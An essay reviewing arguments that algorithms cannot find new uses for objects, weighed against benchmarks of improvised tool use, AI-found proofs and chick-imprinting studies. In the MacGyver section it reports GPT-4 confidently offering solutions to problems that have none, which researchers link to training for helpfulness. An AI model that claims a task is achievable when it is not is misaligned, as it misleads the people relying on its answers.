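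An organism has something at stake because it falls apart unless it keeps working. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison, and sugar is good for it in a way that nothing is good for a stone. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman say that the bacterium has a goal nobody gave it and that its actions come partly from its own internal organisation, though they don't think it is aware that anything is at stake.

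Roli and colleagues say that a computer program has "no freedom from immediacy" because its inputs entirely determine its outputs. This is wrong about current systems. What a language model does depends on its trained weights and on what it has already done in the task, so two models can respond quite differently to the same input. Roli and colleagues could say that this history doesn't count because the model didn't acquire it by maintaining itself. But then their argument depends entirely on self-maintenance, and they still have to show that it makes an agent better at anything besides staying alive.

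### The engine block and the coconut

An affordance is something an object or place lets a particular agent do, such as climb a step. Roli and colleagues argue that an agent's goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another. For example, someone with a leaking ceiling might plug the hole with a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag, then tape over it. Before the leak, nobody had reason to think of the cork as a building material.

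Their main example is an engine block. It was designed to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack a coconut on one of its corners. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance, because the uses depend on goals and circumstances that don't exist yet. One use also doesn't follow from another. Someone who knows that the block makes a good paperweight can infer that it is heavy, but not that it has corners that could crack a coconut.

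They grant that a program could work out that the block can be used to crack coconuts if it were told that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as discovery, because the answer was already implicit in what the programmer supplied. They compare a program's world to a box of Lego, whose bricks can be combined in a huge number of ways, but only in ways their shapes allow. If someone adds sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say any longer what the pieces are.

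Roli and colleagues argue that a robot searching by trial and error would find a new use for an object only by luck, and that nobody could say how long that would take. They imagine a robot whose task is to open coconuts and whose only tool is the engine block. Moving at random, it may bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but it has no basis for treating this as more useful than the fact that the block can slide to the left. If the solution takes several steps, the early ones bring no partial success that the robot could measure and use to guide its search.

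This is a fair description of a robot that starts from nothing. Suppose each step offers 100 possible actions and the task needs five particular ones in the right order. Random attempts then succeed about once in $100^5$, or 10 billion, tries. But people have experience to draw on. Anyone who has cracked eggs and dropped glasses expects hard edges to break shells, and looks for a hard edge. If such experience narrows each step to three plausible actions, only $3^5 = 243$ sequences remain. A robot whose network has learned from text and video of people breaking things could begin with similar expectations.

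Roli and colleagues would say that the robot's designers had then given it the categories it needed. That is true, but general knowledge about corners and shells applies to thousands of objects, and the designers could have supplied it without anyone ever having thought of engine blocks and coconuts together. A person who sees the solution presumably relies on the same three facts.

A use can often be deduced from an object's properties, so it matters less than it seems that one use can't be deduced from another. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) contains a method for writing rules that make such deductions. Each rule states the physical conditions for a use in terms of material, shape, size and surface, joined by "and" or "or". A rule can also apply to a single part of an object, such as a part that is both metal and pointed. That rule can pick out the corner of an engine block even if the person who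 wrote it never thought of engine blocks. Rules of this kind would miss a use that depended on how well an object conducts electricity, which is the sort of gap Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman have in mind. But this gap arises because the vocabulary covers only four properties. Their argument requires them to show that every vocabulary a computer could use has gaps and that people's vocabulary has none.

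### Small worlds and large ones

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) shift the argument from objects to the problem of relevance. They borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has specified the possible situations, moves and goals. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and problems aren't defined in advance. An organism has to define a problem before it can solve it, and Jaeger and colleagues call this process "relevance realization".

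They argue that no algorithm can find new uses for things, because before a program can search for what is relevant, it has to search for where to search. This is a more general form of Dreyfus's regress of frames. They reply in a footnote that a program given several frames and rules for choosing between them just has one larger predefined frame.

Jaeger and colleagues' favourite example, a bacterium, suggests how the regress can stop. The bacterium responds to certain chemicals because its ancestors survived by responding to them, not because it has searched for a criterion that separates sugar from poison. Jaeger and colleagues call this an "evolved automatism" and count it as basic relevance realization. If a response fixed by past selection can stop the regress in a bacterium, a response fixed by training might stop it in a network. They object that a network's training serves somebody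 else's goals, while the bacterium's response keeps the bacterium alive. That difference in purpose is real, but it doesn't show that only the bacterium's mechanism can pick out what is relevant.

Another problem with the footnote is that its reasoning applies equally to people. If a set of frames plus a way of switching between them is just one larger frame, then a person also has only one frame, consisting of everything their brain can do. In a July 2026 interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger says that organisms make up their rules as they go along, whereas machines don't. But a cell rebuilds itself according to fixed chemical laws, much as a network changes its weights by a fixed training procedure. Jaeger thinks the laws of physics don't fully determine how a cell's organisation develops, even though the cell never breaks them. His argument depends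 on this claim, which is much more controversial than the observation that cells repair themselves.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) also discusses the relevance problem. The first of its three contrasts between living and algorithmic systems is that organisms manufacture themselves and so have goals of their own, while programs get their goals from people.

The second is embodiment. Computer designers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run any program. In a cell the two are inseparable, since genes encode the proteins that read the genes. Jaeger argues that putting a program into a robot doesn't change this, because the sensors still convert the world into numbers before the program receives anything. He grants that animal senses may do some encoding too, but points out that an animal grows its own eyes. It is hard to see why that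 should matter for competence, since a driver whose eye has an artificial lens can still see the flooded junction.

The last contrast, between large and small worlds, depends on what counts as the algorithm's world. The camera image of the junction is a definite grid of numbers, so in that sense everything in it is explicit. But a program with well-defined data can still face an ill-defined problem. Whether the figure in the image is a police officer is as unclear from the numbers as it is from the driver's seat.

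### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be computed"

Roli and colleagues argue that no algorithm can handle the possible uses of a thing because nobody can list them. Yet programs often produce things that nobody has listed. For example, two lines of code can print the whole numbers for ever, including numbers that nobody has written down. Roli and colleagues could reply that the rule for generating the numbers already defines the list. Their argument then depends on whether any rule could generate uses.

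A crude one can. Suppose that a description of a use takes up at most 1,000 characters, drawn from 30 letters and other symbols, with blanks to fill any space left over. The number of possible descriptions is

$$30^{1000} \approx 10^{1477}$$

and a program could generate them all in alphabetical order, given absurd amounts of time. Nearly all of them are gibberish. But they include every use of an engine block that anyone has described, or ever will describe, in that many characters.

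The same goes for movements. If a robot arm has seven joints, each with 1,000 possible positions, and changes position ten times a second, there are $10^{12{,}600}$ possible one-minute sequences. Human arms move more smoothly, but nerves and muscles also have limited precision, and a thousandth of a millimetre makes no difference when handling a coconut. Uses of the tape and the cutter also fall within such a space, because a program can describe a cut by its coordinates.

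If every combination in a space of possibilities counts as "predefined", then so does everything people say and nearly everything they do with their hands. Either something new can come out of a predefined space, or people never produce anything new. Roli and colleagues can reply that a string of letters means nothing until someone understands it, and that the difficulty is finding the few useful strings among the gibberish. That difficulty is real, and it is why nobody would build a robot that tried every sentence in turn. But it is a problem of search, and the impossibility of listing every use doesn't show whether an agent can find a good one quickly enough.

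No program can fully list certain collections. For example, Turing's proof about the halting problem implies that no program can list every program that never stops without also listing some that do stop. But programs can still prove that many particular programs never stop. Similarly, an agent with a coconut needs only one good use for the engine block. The 2022 paper also contains no proof that the uses of an engine block form a collection of this kind.

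The paper compares its conclusion to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. According to the paper, a model can always be extended to cover a new behaviour but will never cover everything. The comparison weakens the paper's case, because the paper also notes that relevant statements which escape number theory are exceedingly rare in practice, and an artificial agent with gaps that rare would be extremely capable.

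In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger applies the same reasoning to brain cells. In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job, until the whole brain is a machine. Jaeger objects that nobody can write down everything a neuron does, since that depends on its history and its neighbours, so nobody could know that a device did the same job. This is a good reason to doubt that a person would survive such an operation, but it has less bearing on artificial agents, which don't have to replace a neuron.

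Jaeger also gives a mathematical argument that nobody can define all the states a cell could get into. Protein folding depends on the conditions inside the cell, and those conditions depend on folded proteins, so each has to appear in the definition of the other. But circularity alone doesn't prevent computation. Jaeger's own example of a harmless circular definition is "the biggest fish in the pond", which picks out a fish by referring to a group that includes it, and that fish can be found by measuring all the fish in the pond. Programs also routinely calculate quantities that depend on each other. If $x = 1 + y/2$ and $y = 1 + x/2$, a program that starts both at zero and keeps recalculating them will approach 2 for each. Jaeger accepts that simulations can reproduce a cell's behaviour in part, and claims only that they will always miss some of its possible futures. That is a much weaker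 claim than that no program can do some particular thing a crow does.

The word "deductively" is also a problem, because a computer can follow its instructions exactly and still reach conclusions that aren't deductions. A network can do its arithmetic correctly, assign a 60% probability to the figure at the junction being an officer, and still be wrong about the figure, whereas a valid deduction from true premises always has a true conclusion. Roli and colleagues are right that deduction from fixed premises never introduces a new category, but a network's guesses about the world aren't deductions in this sense.

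Roli and colleagues' best empirical evidence comes from artificial life, the attempt to get evolution going inside a computer. In a simulation called Avida, digital organisms compete, reproduce and sometimes become parasites, but they can exploit only the food sources that the programmers made edible. Roli and colleagues report that such simulations all tend to get stuck at some level of complexity. Their theory would explain this, but so would the simplicity of the simulated worlds, which contain far less to discover than a pond does.

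### If an imitation works

One objection that Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman anticipate is that deep learning finds patterns that no programmer put in. They answer that the designers still choose the data and the standard for measuring improvement during training, and that without any standard, an accidental pattern would be as meaningful as any other. That is correct, but an agent can learn broadly from a narrow standard of success. To predict the next word in millions of documents, a network has to learn a good deal about shells, tools and police officers, although nobody specified what it should learn about them.

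Another objection is that programs surprise their makers. Roli and colleagues reply that even a chess program's most surprising move follows from its rules, and that we are unable to follow so many steps. This is true, but a grandmaster's moves may also follow from the state of the grandmaster's brain, so the reply may not distinguish programs from people.

They largely agree with the objection that future technology may escape the limit, since their argument is only about the present kind of computing. In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger says he has nothing against the idea that someone could build a self-maintaining device with some sort of judgement, but he thinks it is a long way off and would need a radically different design.

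The objection they call "quite serious" is that observation may not be able to distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation. They admit that people are easily fooled. At a science museum in San Francisco, a dot of red light used to slip away whenever visitors tried to touch it. It seemed to do this on purpose, although simple feedback controlled it. They offer no behavioural test to settle such cases. They defend their theory by arguing that it explains more, because it accounts for self-repair as well as purposeful behaviour.

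That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt it, but it makes the supposed limit on artificial agents an odd one. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, repeat the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. The remark has some force for their subject, consciousness, which they think depends on metabolism or something like it. It doesn't carry over to improvisation, because a robot that merely imitates improvising still breaks the coconut.

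The claim that algorithms cannot jury-rig can therefore mean two things. It may mean that programs will fail at tasks that require improvised tools. Experiments can check this, and benchmarks such as *CreativityBench* (2026) already test whether AI systems can find new uses for parts of everyday objects. It could instead mean that nothing a program does will count as improvising, however well it works. No experiment can refute that version of the claim, but it also doesn't limit what artificial agents can do.

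### Mathematical insight and the proofs of 2026

The paper gives mathematical discovery as its example of a human activity that algorithms can't capture. Roli and colleagues quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, describing how he stumbled about in a dark room, bumping into the furniture, until he found the light switch and went on to the next dark room. They write that each passage from one room to the next is an insight, which is neither a deduction nor an induction. They use the same image to explain why their robot will never open the coconut.

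In 2026 AI systems solved problems at least as famous as Fermat's Last Theorem. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November and was also found with AI.

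If discovering such proofs takes insight, then algorithms can have insights, and if it doesn't, then Wiles's description of exploring dark rooms is no evidence that people do anything an algorithm can't.

The example was awkward to begin with, because a formal proof is a finite string of symbols, and a program that generated every string and checked each one would eventually reach every proof. Proofs therefore lie in a predefined space in the same sense that is supposed to rule out real novelty. Wiles still needed years to find his, and it still counts as a discovery even though it was already in that space.

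Jaeger had a reply available before any of this happened. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* lists intricate mathematical proofs with many steps among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms outperform people. The Navier–Stokes problem is well defined, since a computer can check whether a proposed proof is valid, but the same was true of Fermat's Last Theorem. Jaeger can therefore use this reply to keep the theory of small worlds, but he has to give up the example of Wiles.

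A defender could also point out that people wrote the mathematics the agents learned from, and may have hinted at where to look. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. But Wiles also built on other people's mathematics, and mathematicians often hear about one another's methods.

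The stronger reply is that people chose the problems. Mathematicians decide which questions deserve years of work, and they sometimes invent a concept that makes a new question possible. Jaeger puts most weight on this point in the Brain Inspired interview. He says that current AI shows plenty of intelligence if intelligence means solving problems, but that this definition leaves out finding the problem worth solving. A program could propose conjectures and rank them by how much they would interest mathematicians. Jaeger could still ask what the program itself cares about, even if it had a good model of what mathematicians care about.

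### Where the goals come from

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) describes an imaginary factory that can make any object but makes nothing until someone presses a button and names one, just as a driverless car goes nowhere without a destination. An agent that works for months may set itself thousands of smaller goals, but they all derive from an instruction or a training objective that people chose.

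Even software that repairs itself is in this position. *Dalek* (2026) describes a system of software agents that can recover lost members and replace its rules from one generation to the next. The system comes closer to self-maintenance than most programs do. But its tasks and the general-purpose AI model it runs on come from outside, and maintaining itself gives the system no stake in those tasks.

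Theories that treat people and programs the same way also need a source for the agent's goals. According to *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025), a chair allows sitting whether or not anyone notices, and an agent infers what it can do from limited information, then picks the action with the highest predicted usefulness and confidence. This explains how a program could discover a use, but not why anything should be useful to it.

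Roli and colleagues are right that an organism's most basic goals come from its own way of existing, while an artificial agent's come from people. But their conclusion that the agent can't find new ways to reach its goals doesn't follow. A cook who opens coconuts for other people's lunch has as much reason as a hungry person to notice that the engine block could crack them. Organisms didn't choose their most basic goals either. They want to stay alive because those that didn't try to survive left fewer descendants.

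López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) are sympathetic to the theory and build on the same biology in *A Matter of Time*, but they are more cautious. They say that having a purpose of one's own is one of several signs of agency and can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. They distinguish regenerating oneself, pursuing goals, anticipating the future and opening up new possibilities, so that researchers can test for each.

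Where an agent's goals come from should matter most in situations its instructions don't cover. A person hired to open coconuts will stop if the kitchen catches fire, because they have other things at stake. An artificial agent will stop only if its training or instructions gave enough weight to fires. Designers can provide for this, and a network learns many such priorities from what people have written. But an agent with the wrong priorities doesn't starve, as a bacterium would, and may carry on until somebody notices. A long and loosely defined job, such as running a shop, therefore tests this part of the argument better than opening a coconut does.

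## Tests of improvised tool use

If Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are right that no algorithm can find new uses for things, programs should do badly when the usual tool for a job is missing. Several groups have tested this by taking the tool away and comparing what people and language models use instead. Such tests can measure three abilities: choosing the best substitute from a list, proposing a use and a plan without a list, and carrying out the job with real objects. Someone can succeed at the first two and fail at the third, for example by realizing that a saucepan can drive in a nail but bending the nail when they try it.

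### The first comparisons with people

In 2023, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested the choice of improvised tools. One task was to draw a circle without a compass, choosing from a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. Rulers and compasses often appear together, in pencil cases and in text, so anyone who relies on association will pick the ruler. The right answer is the teapot, because its round base can be traced.

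Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), who later adapted the experiment, report in *Reasoning about Affordances* that adults chose correctly 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. Guessing would give 33%. When asked which object went best with the usual tool, GPT-4 did about as well as people (83.3% against 84.9%). It had apparently learned the associations but was worse than people at setting them aside. Yiu and her co-authors suggested that learning from text might not be enough for this kind of innovation. But GPT-4 trailed the children by less than the children trailed the adults (9.3 points against 10.5), and Gjerde and colleagues point out that nobody concluded that children can't innovate.

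*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests whether solvers can propose solutions to everyday problems. Solvers are told which objects are available and write out the steps, and human judges rate the result. GPT-4 wrote the problems, added details that ruled out an earlier solution, and then added objects that were probably no help. Human checkers removed the ambiguous problems, leaving 1,683. One requires using a wine bottle as a rolling pin. In 377 of them, the goal can't be reached, and the right answer is to explain why.

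On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen human answer was right 65% of the time. Most of the models were right 35% to 42% of the time. They often proposed steps that were physically impossible, or suggested things like lifting out an egg yolk with chopsticks. People were more often held back by a lack of specialist knowledge. They beat GPT-4 on household problems, but GPT-4 did better on gardening, farming and fishing.

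These totals combine two skills, finding solutions and recognising when none exists. When Tian and colleagues collected several answers to each problem, GPT-4 was slightly better than the average person at finding a workable solution, although its solutions were often clumsy. It did worse overall because it seldom recognised unsolvable problems and offered solutions to them anyway. Tian and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it was trained to be helpful. This is a serious fault in an assistant, but it is almost the opposite of being unable to think of new uses for objects. They suggest that people did worse on the solvable problems because of functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in terms of its normal use, which psychologists were already studying in the 1940s.

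### Twenty new problems

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems so that models could not have memorised the answers. Each offers four objects to replace a missing tool. One would work but is not associated with the tool, two are associated with it but unsuitable, and one is irrelevant. In the first experiment, 100 people in Britain answered all 20 problems, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each answered them many times.

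GPT-4o's score depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers told it to name only the object it chose, it scored about 12 points below people. When they told it to assess each object separately before choosing, it scored 85%, less than one point below the human mean. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik had not tried such an instruction, so some of the gap they found may have come from making GPT-4 answer without reasoning first. GPT-3.5 remained far behind with both prompts.

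A second experiment, with 296 people, added two harder versions. One offered nine objects instead of four, which lowered the expected score from random guessing from 25% to 11%. The other showed the four objects as pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Four objects, in words | Nine objects, in words | Four objects, in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
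| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, told to assess each object | 86.0 | not tested | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to assess each object | 81.0 | not tested | 59.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | not tested |

The extra objects lowered people's scores by 9 points and the two better models' scores by about 10. Gjerde and colleagues had expected a significant drop only in the older models. If GPT-4o had been relying on a fragile trick, the extra wrong options would probably have lowered its score much more than people's.

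The pictures made little difference to the scores of people or GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5's score fell by 28 points. Claude 3.5 had solved most of the same problems in words, so a lack of knowledge about the objects doesn't explain the drop. It had trouble either recognising the objects in the pictures or applying its knowledge to them once recognised. GPT-4o is also artificial and didn't have this problem, so the fault lies in how Claude 3.5 handles images.

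### The hot cake, the swimming cap and the cucumber

In one of the 20 problems, a hot cake has to come out of the oven and there are no oven mittens. The options are a balloon, a saucepan lid, a beach towel and a chef's hat. A mitten slows the heat reaching the hand and bends so that the hand can grip the tin. A beach towel folded a few times does both, although it has nothing to do with baking. A saucepan lid survives the heat but is stiff and hard to grip with, and a metal one soon gets hot.

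Claude 3 chose the lid in 14 of 15 attempts, usually on the grounds that it would give a good grip. Its answers described towels as insulating but gave the thinness of beach towels as a drawback, and only one mentioned folding the towel. Claude 3.5 chose the towel all 15 times, and 14 of its answers included a suggestion to fold it.

The cake problem isn't a very hard test of novelty, because people have long used towels to pick up hot dishes, and a folded chef's hat might work if necessary. On stranger items, GPT-4o always chose a swimming cap to carry water and a wig to sweep the floor, while GPT-3.5 chose the cap 10% of the time and never chose the wig. GPT-3.5's explanation was that a swimming cap is designed to keep water out, but a cap held upside down would keep water in for the same reason.

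Nobody told the models that the cap was waterproof or that a wig has something like bristles. Roli and colleagues accept that a program can deduce a use from properties that someone has supplied, but here the models had to supply the properties themselves and identify the relevant ones. The models learned those properties from human writing, but most people also have no experience of sweeping a floor with a wig.

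The cucumber problem is the best evidence in the experiment for the claim that competence needs a body. The task is to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife, and 80% of people chose a ruler. Both GPT models did very badly. They tended to pick a vegetable peeler and to reject the ruler as not sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without having handled such things, it may be hard to know that a thin, stiff edge will go through something as soft as cucumber. That is plausible, but this is one problem out of 20, and a peeler does at least have a blade. GPT-4o also solved problems that GPT-3.5 had failed, although neither model had any experience of handling objects.

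### Choosing the part as well as the object

*CreativityBench*, published in May 2026, is a much larger test of choosing tools. GPT-5.2 first built a database of household objects from eight settings, such as kitchens, garages and gardens. It divided each object into parts and described properties of each part such as material, shape, stiffness and temperature. It then wrote one normal use and five improvised uses for every part, and graded the improvised ones by how natural they were. The database contains 3,816 objects, 26,238 parts and about 157,000 uses. Many of the objects are variants of one another. For example, a dry, empty vacuum bag counts separately from a full one because the empty bag can store things and the full one can serve as a cushion.

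The makers then picked a use, such as cutting tape with the edge of a key, and had GPT-5.2 write a situation in which it would help, without mentioning the object. GPT-5.2 also compared the intended part with the object's other parts and with the parts of other objects. The makers picked a different use if another part of the same object was better or nearly as good, and they left out any other object that had such a part. This produced 14,280 tasks, each with 3 to 12 wrong objects. The solver reads a full description of every part, then names an object and a part and explains how to use it.

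On average, the ten models tested named the right object 51% of the time, and both the right object and the right part 19% of the time, a relative drop of 63%. A separate model graded the explanations only for answers that got both right, and gave them an average of 3.0 out of 5 for correctness. Qwen3-32B, an open model from China, scored highest, with 62% for the object and 26% for both. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 18%, but its explanations were better when it got both right.

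Model size had a weak effect. In the Qwen family, increasing the size from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the full score from 19% to 25%, and increasing it to 32 billion added only one more point. GPT-5 Mini scored 17%, just below the much larger GPT-5.2. The test's makers conclude that creative tool use is a separate ability that doesn't simply come with general reasoning.

These scores are low, but they compare well with guessing and with human performance. The average task has 8 or 9 objects with about seven parts each, so a guesser would name the right object about 14% of the time, and both the right object and the right part about 2% of the time. The test's makers also gave 100 of the tasks to ten people with a background in science or engineering. They named the right object 45% of the time and both object and part 15% of the time, which is worse than the average model. Their score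 fell by 68% when the part counted too, so the models' fall of 63% is not evidence of a weakness peculiar to machines.

The test's developers attribute the human scores to the effort of keeping dozens of written descriptions in mind. In a real kitchen, a person can see at a glance which objects are stiff and which are sharp. The test removes this advantage, which is people's main one, so it can't show that people are better than models at improvising tools. It is also a poor test of Roli and colleagues' argument that programs need ready-made categories, because the descriptions supply categories of that sort.

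### Answers that a language model wrote

The scores may also be low because some of the "wrong" answers are as good as the official ones. GPT-5.2 wrote the objects, uses, problems and answers, and judged which answer was best. When it later took the test, it agreed with its own answers 18% of the time. This could be because inventing a puzzle is easier than solving one. But if five of the 60 or so parts in a typical task would do the job equally well, even a perfect solver would choose the official one only 20% of the time.

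The makers tried to exclude such cases, but they again used GPT-5.2 to judge them. People checked 0.1% of the output, which would include about 14 tasks, and the makers report that 98% passed. The ten people who took the test rated how convincing the official answers were, giving them an average of 3.6 out of 5. This suggests that the answers are mostly sensible, but it doesn't establish that each one is the best of 60.

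The makers also had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compare the wrong answers with the official ones, and it picked the official ones more than 95% of the time. This is weak support for the official answers, because its prompt included GPT-5.2's reasons for preferring them, under a heading that called those reasons the ground truth. Only a judge who didn't know which answer was official could settle which is better, ideally a person with the objects in front of them.

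I wouldn't throw the benchmark out over this.

The errors would have to be very uneven to distort comparisons of the same model under different conditions. In one such comparison, a variant of the test showed models only the names of the objects, and they had to ask for each description. GPT-5.2's full score fell from 14% to 8% on the tasks used for this comparison, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 25% to 7%. Both models usually settled on an answer after two or three turns. When a model got both the object and the part wrong, in most cases it had never looked at the right object.

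This is a practical form of the relevance problem, since the solver has to decide what to examine closely before knowing what it will find. The models did badly, mostly because they stopped looking too soon.

### Pictures, and what training changed

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, made this searching the main task. They generated pictures from the same store of objects. A model first sees a whole room, then requests a closer view of an object or one of its parts, and chooses when to answer. People checked and corrected all 333 test tasks, which makes the answers more trustworthy than those of *CreativityBench*. The main results compare models only with each other, so they don't show whether people would do better.

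The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose the right object and part 24% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 19%, after looking closely at fewer than two objects on average. In one task, damp hair and soap block the narrow overflow slot of a sink. The intended tool is a beard trimmer's plastic clip-on comb, because its teeth fit the slot and can't cut anyone, but one small model chose a razor blade.

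Some of the official answers are still debatable. In another task, a metal hook is pressing into a painted wall, and the answer is the rubber pad from the end of a shower rod. An untrained model chose a towel. Qian and colleagues correctly object that a towel may bunch up or slip, but many people would have used one anyway.

The researchers then trained two small models on 868 other tasks, with different rooms and objects. They first had the models imitate examples of a careful search, in which the solver keeps track of what it has yet to inspect. Then they used pairs of responses to the same situation to train the models to favour responses that relied on what the picture showed over ones that were fluent but wrong, for example because they described an object as having a feature it lacked.

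The smaller model, with 4 billion weights, went from 16% to 42%, more than twice GPT-5.4's score, and needed 6 turns per task instead of 19. The training and test tasks came from the same store and the same procedure, so the model may partly have learned what sort of answer the researchers prefer. But it had to apply what it learned to objects that were not in its training tasks. Training on about 24,500 examples of better searching removed a good part of the failure, which would not have happened if that part had come from the model's artificial origin.

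Two other findings from *CreativityBench* did not hold in tests with pictures. In the written test, models did better when the intended use was common and when the wrong objects offered similar uses. With pictures, common uses gave no consistent advantage, and wrong objects with similar uses made the tasks harder. The written results are therefore weak evidence that models can handle only familiar kinds of improvisation.

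All these scores are also somewhat old. GPT-5.4 was the newest OpenAI model in either study, and by December 2026 the company had moved on to its GPT-6 series. Newer models may still do better despite the weak effect of size, because a new generation differs from the last in its training as well as its size. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 on the swimming cap and the wig shows how much performance can improve in one or two generations.

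### Using real objects

None of these five studies had anyone carry out a solution. Gjerde and colleagues say that judging objects well in text is not the same as using them, and call for tests in which models manipulate objects in real or simulated settings. Qian and colleagues describe their generated pictures as an intermediate step that can't replace such tests.

Carrying out a solution gives feedback that writing it down does not. A person who lifts a hot cake tin with a towel feels the heat coming through and adds another fold. Someone cutting a cucumber with a ruler finds out within a second whether it works, and can press harder or try the peeler. This feedback could make real tasks easier than written ones for an agent that learns from its attempts, but having to handle objects such as the towel also makes them harder.

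A robot that drops the cake would therefore prove little about improvisation, since it might have chosen the right tool but handled it clumsily. One way to tell is to have a person operate the same robot from another room, through the same cameras. If the person gets the cake out and the program never tries the towel, the program failed to improvise. The problem is the robot's hands if both choose the towel and drop the cake.

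Using real objects would also allow a comparison with crows, which Landgrebe and Smith say no machine will match. A crow can't read a list of four household objects, but it can use whatever objects are nearby to pull food out of a tube. A robot could try the same task with the same objects if it were first given the goal of retrieving what was inside.

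## Newborn chicks and artificial networks raised on the same views

A crow that pulls food out of a tube may owe some of its skill to evolution. If animals inherit something that training can't supply, it should be easiest to find in animals that have had little time to learn. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and owes little to clever learning. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

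Learning takes time. Zador imagines a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and a competitor that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally good, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is worth the delay when the surroundings change too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

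### What fits in a genome

Zador also calculates how much an animal could inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in all, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections (synapses) each, so about $10^{14}$ synapses. Picking out one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits. A full list of targets would therefore need

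$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

which is some 600,000 times what the genome holds, even before the list says how strong each connection is.

The roundworm *C. elegans* avoids this problem because it has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. At 9 bits per synapse, listing its connections takes only 63,000 bits. In larger brains, the genome has to contain rules for growing the wiring. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire a brain of any size. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is useful, because rules too short to describe every circuit have to work for many of them. The parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing, for example, are wired in much the same way.

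So newborns can't inherit a huge stock of finished knowledge. But a short rule may be very hard to find. Zador's example is "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", which fits on one line but takes an enormous amount of computing to carry out. The rules for wiring brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, through trial and error across quadrillions of animals.

We also can't use the calculation to work out how much of a newborn's ability is inherited, since a short rule can produce something as elaborate as a burrow. Some inherited rules may be very slight. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes a 2026 model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort in which several weak biases, each unreliable alone, together let an inexperienced animal choose well. Researchers have to control everything a newborn sees to find out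 what it has inherited.

### One object in a white box

Justin Wood, Samantha Wood, Lalit Pandey and colleagues at Indiana University raise chicks in controlled visual surroundings. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. In a study published in 2013, Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each one in its own white chamber, 66 cm long and 42 cm wide, with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one on a screen, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint on such an object, meaning they become attached to it and try to stay close.

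In the second week, one screen showed the chick's own object and the other showed an unfamiliar one of the same size and colour. The chick's object appeared from 12 ranges of angle, 11 of them new. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. With these shapes, turning an object often changes the image more than swapping it for the other one, so a chick that only matched images would often go to the wrong screen. The chicks did well across all 12 ranges. Wood concluded that the newborn brain has inherent machinery for recognising objects from any angle.

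In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn this ability from the same views. They copied the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera through it, and recorded up to 80,000 small images for each of the experiment's four versions. The networks started with random weights and trained only on these images.

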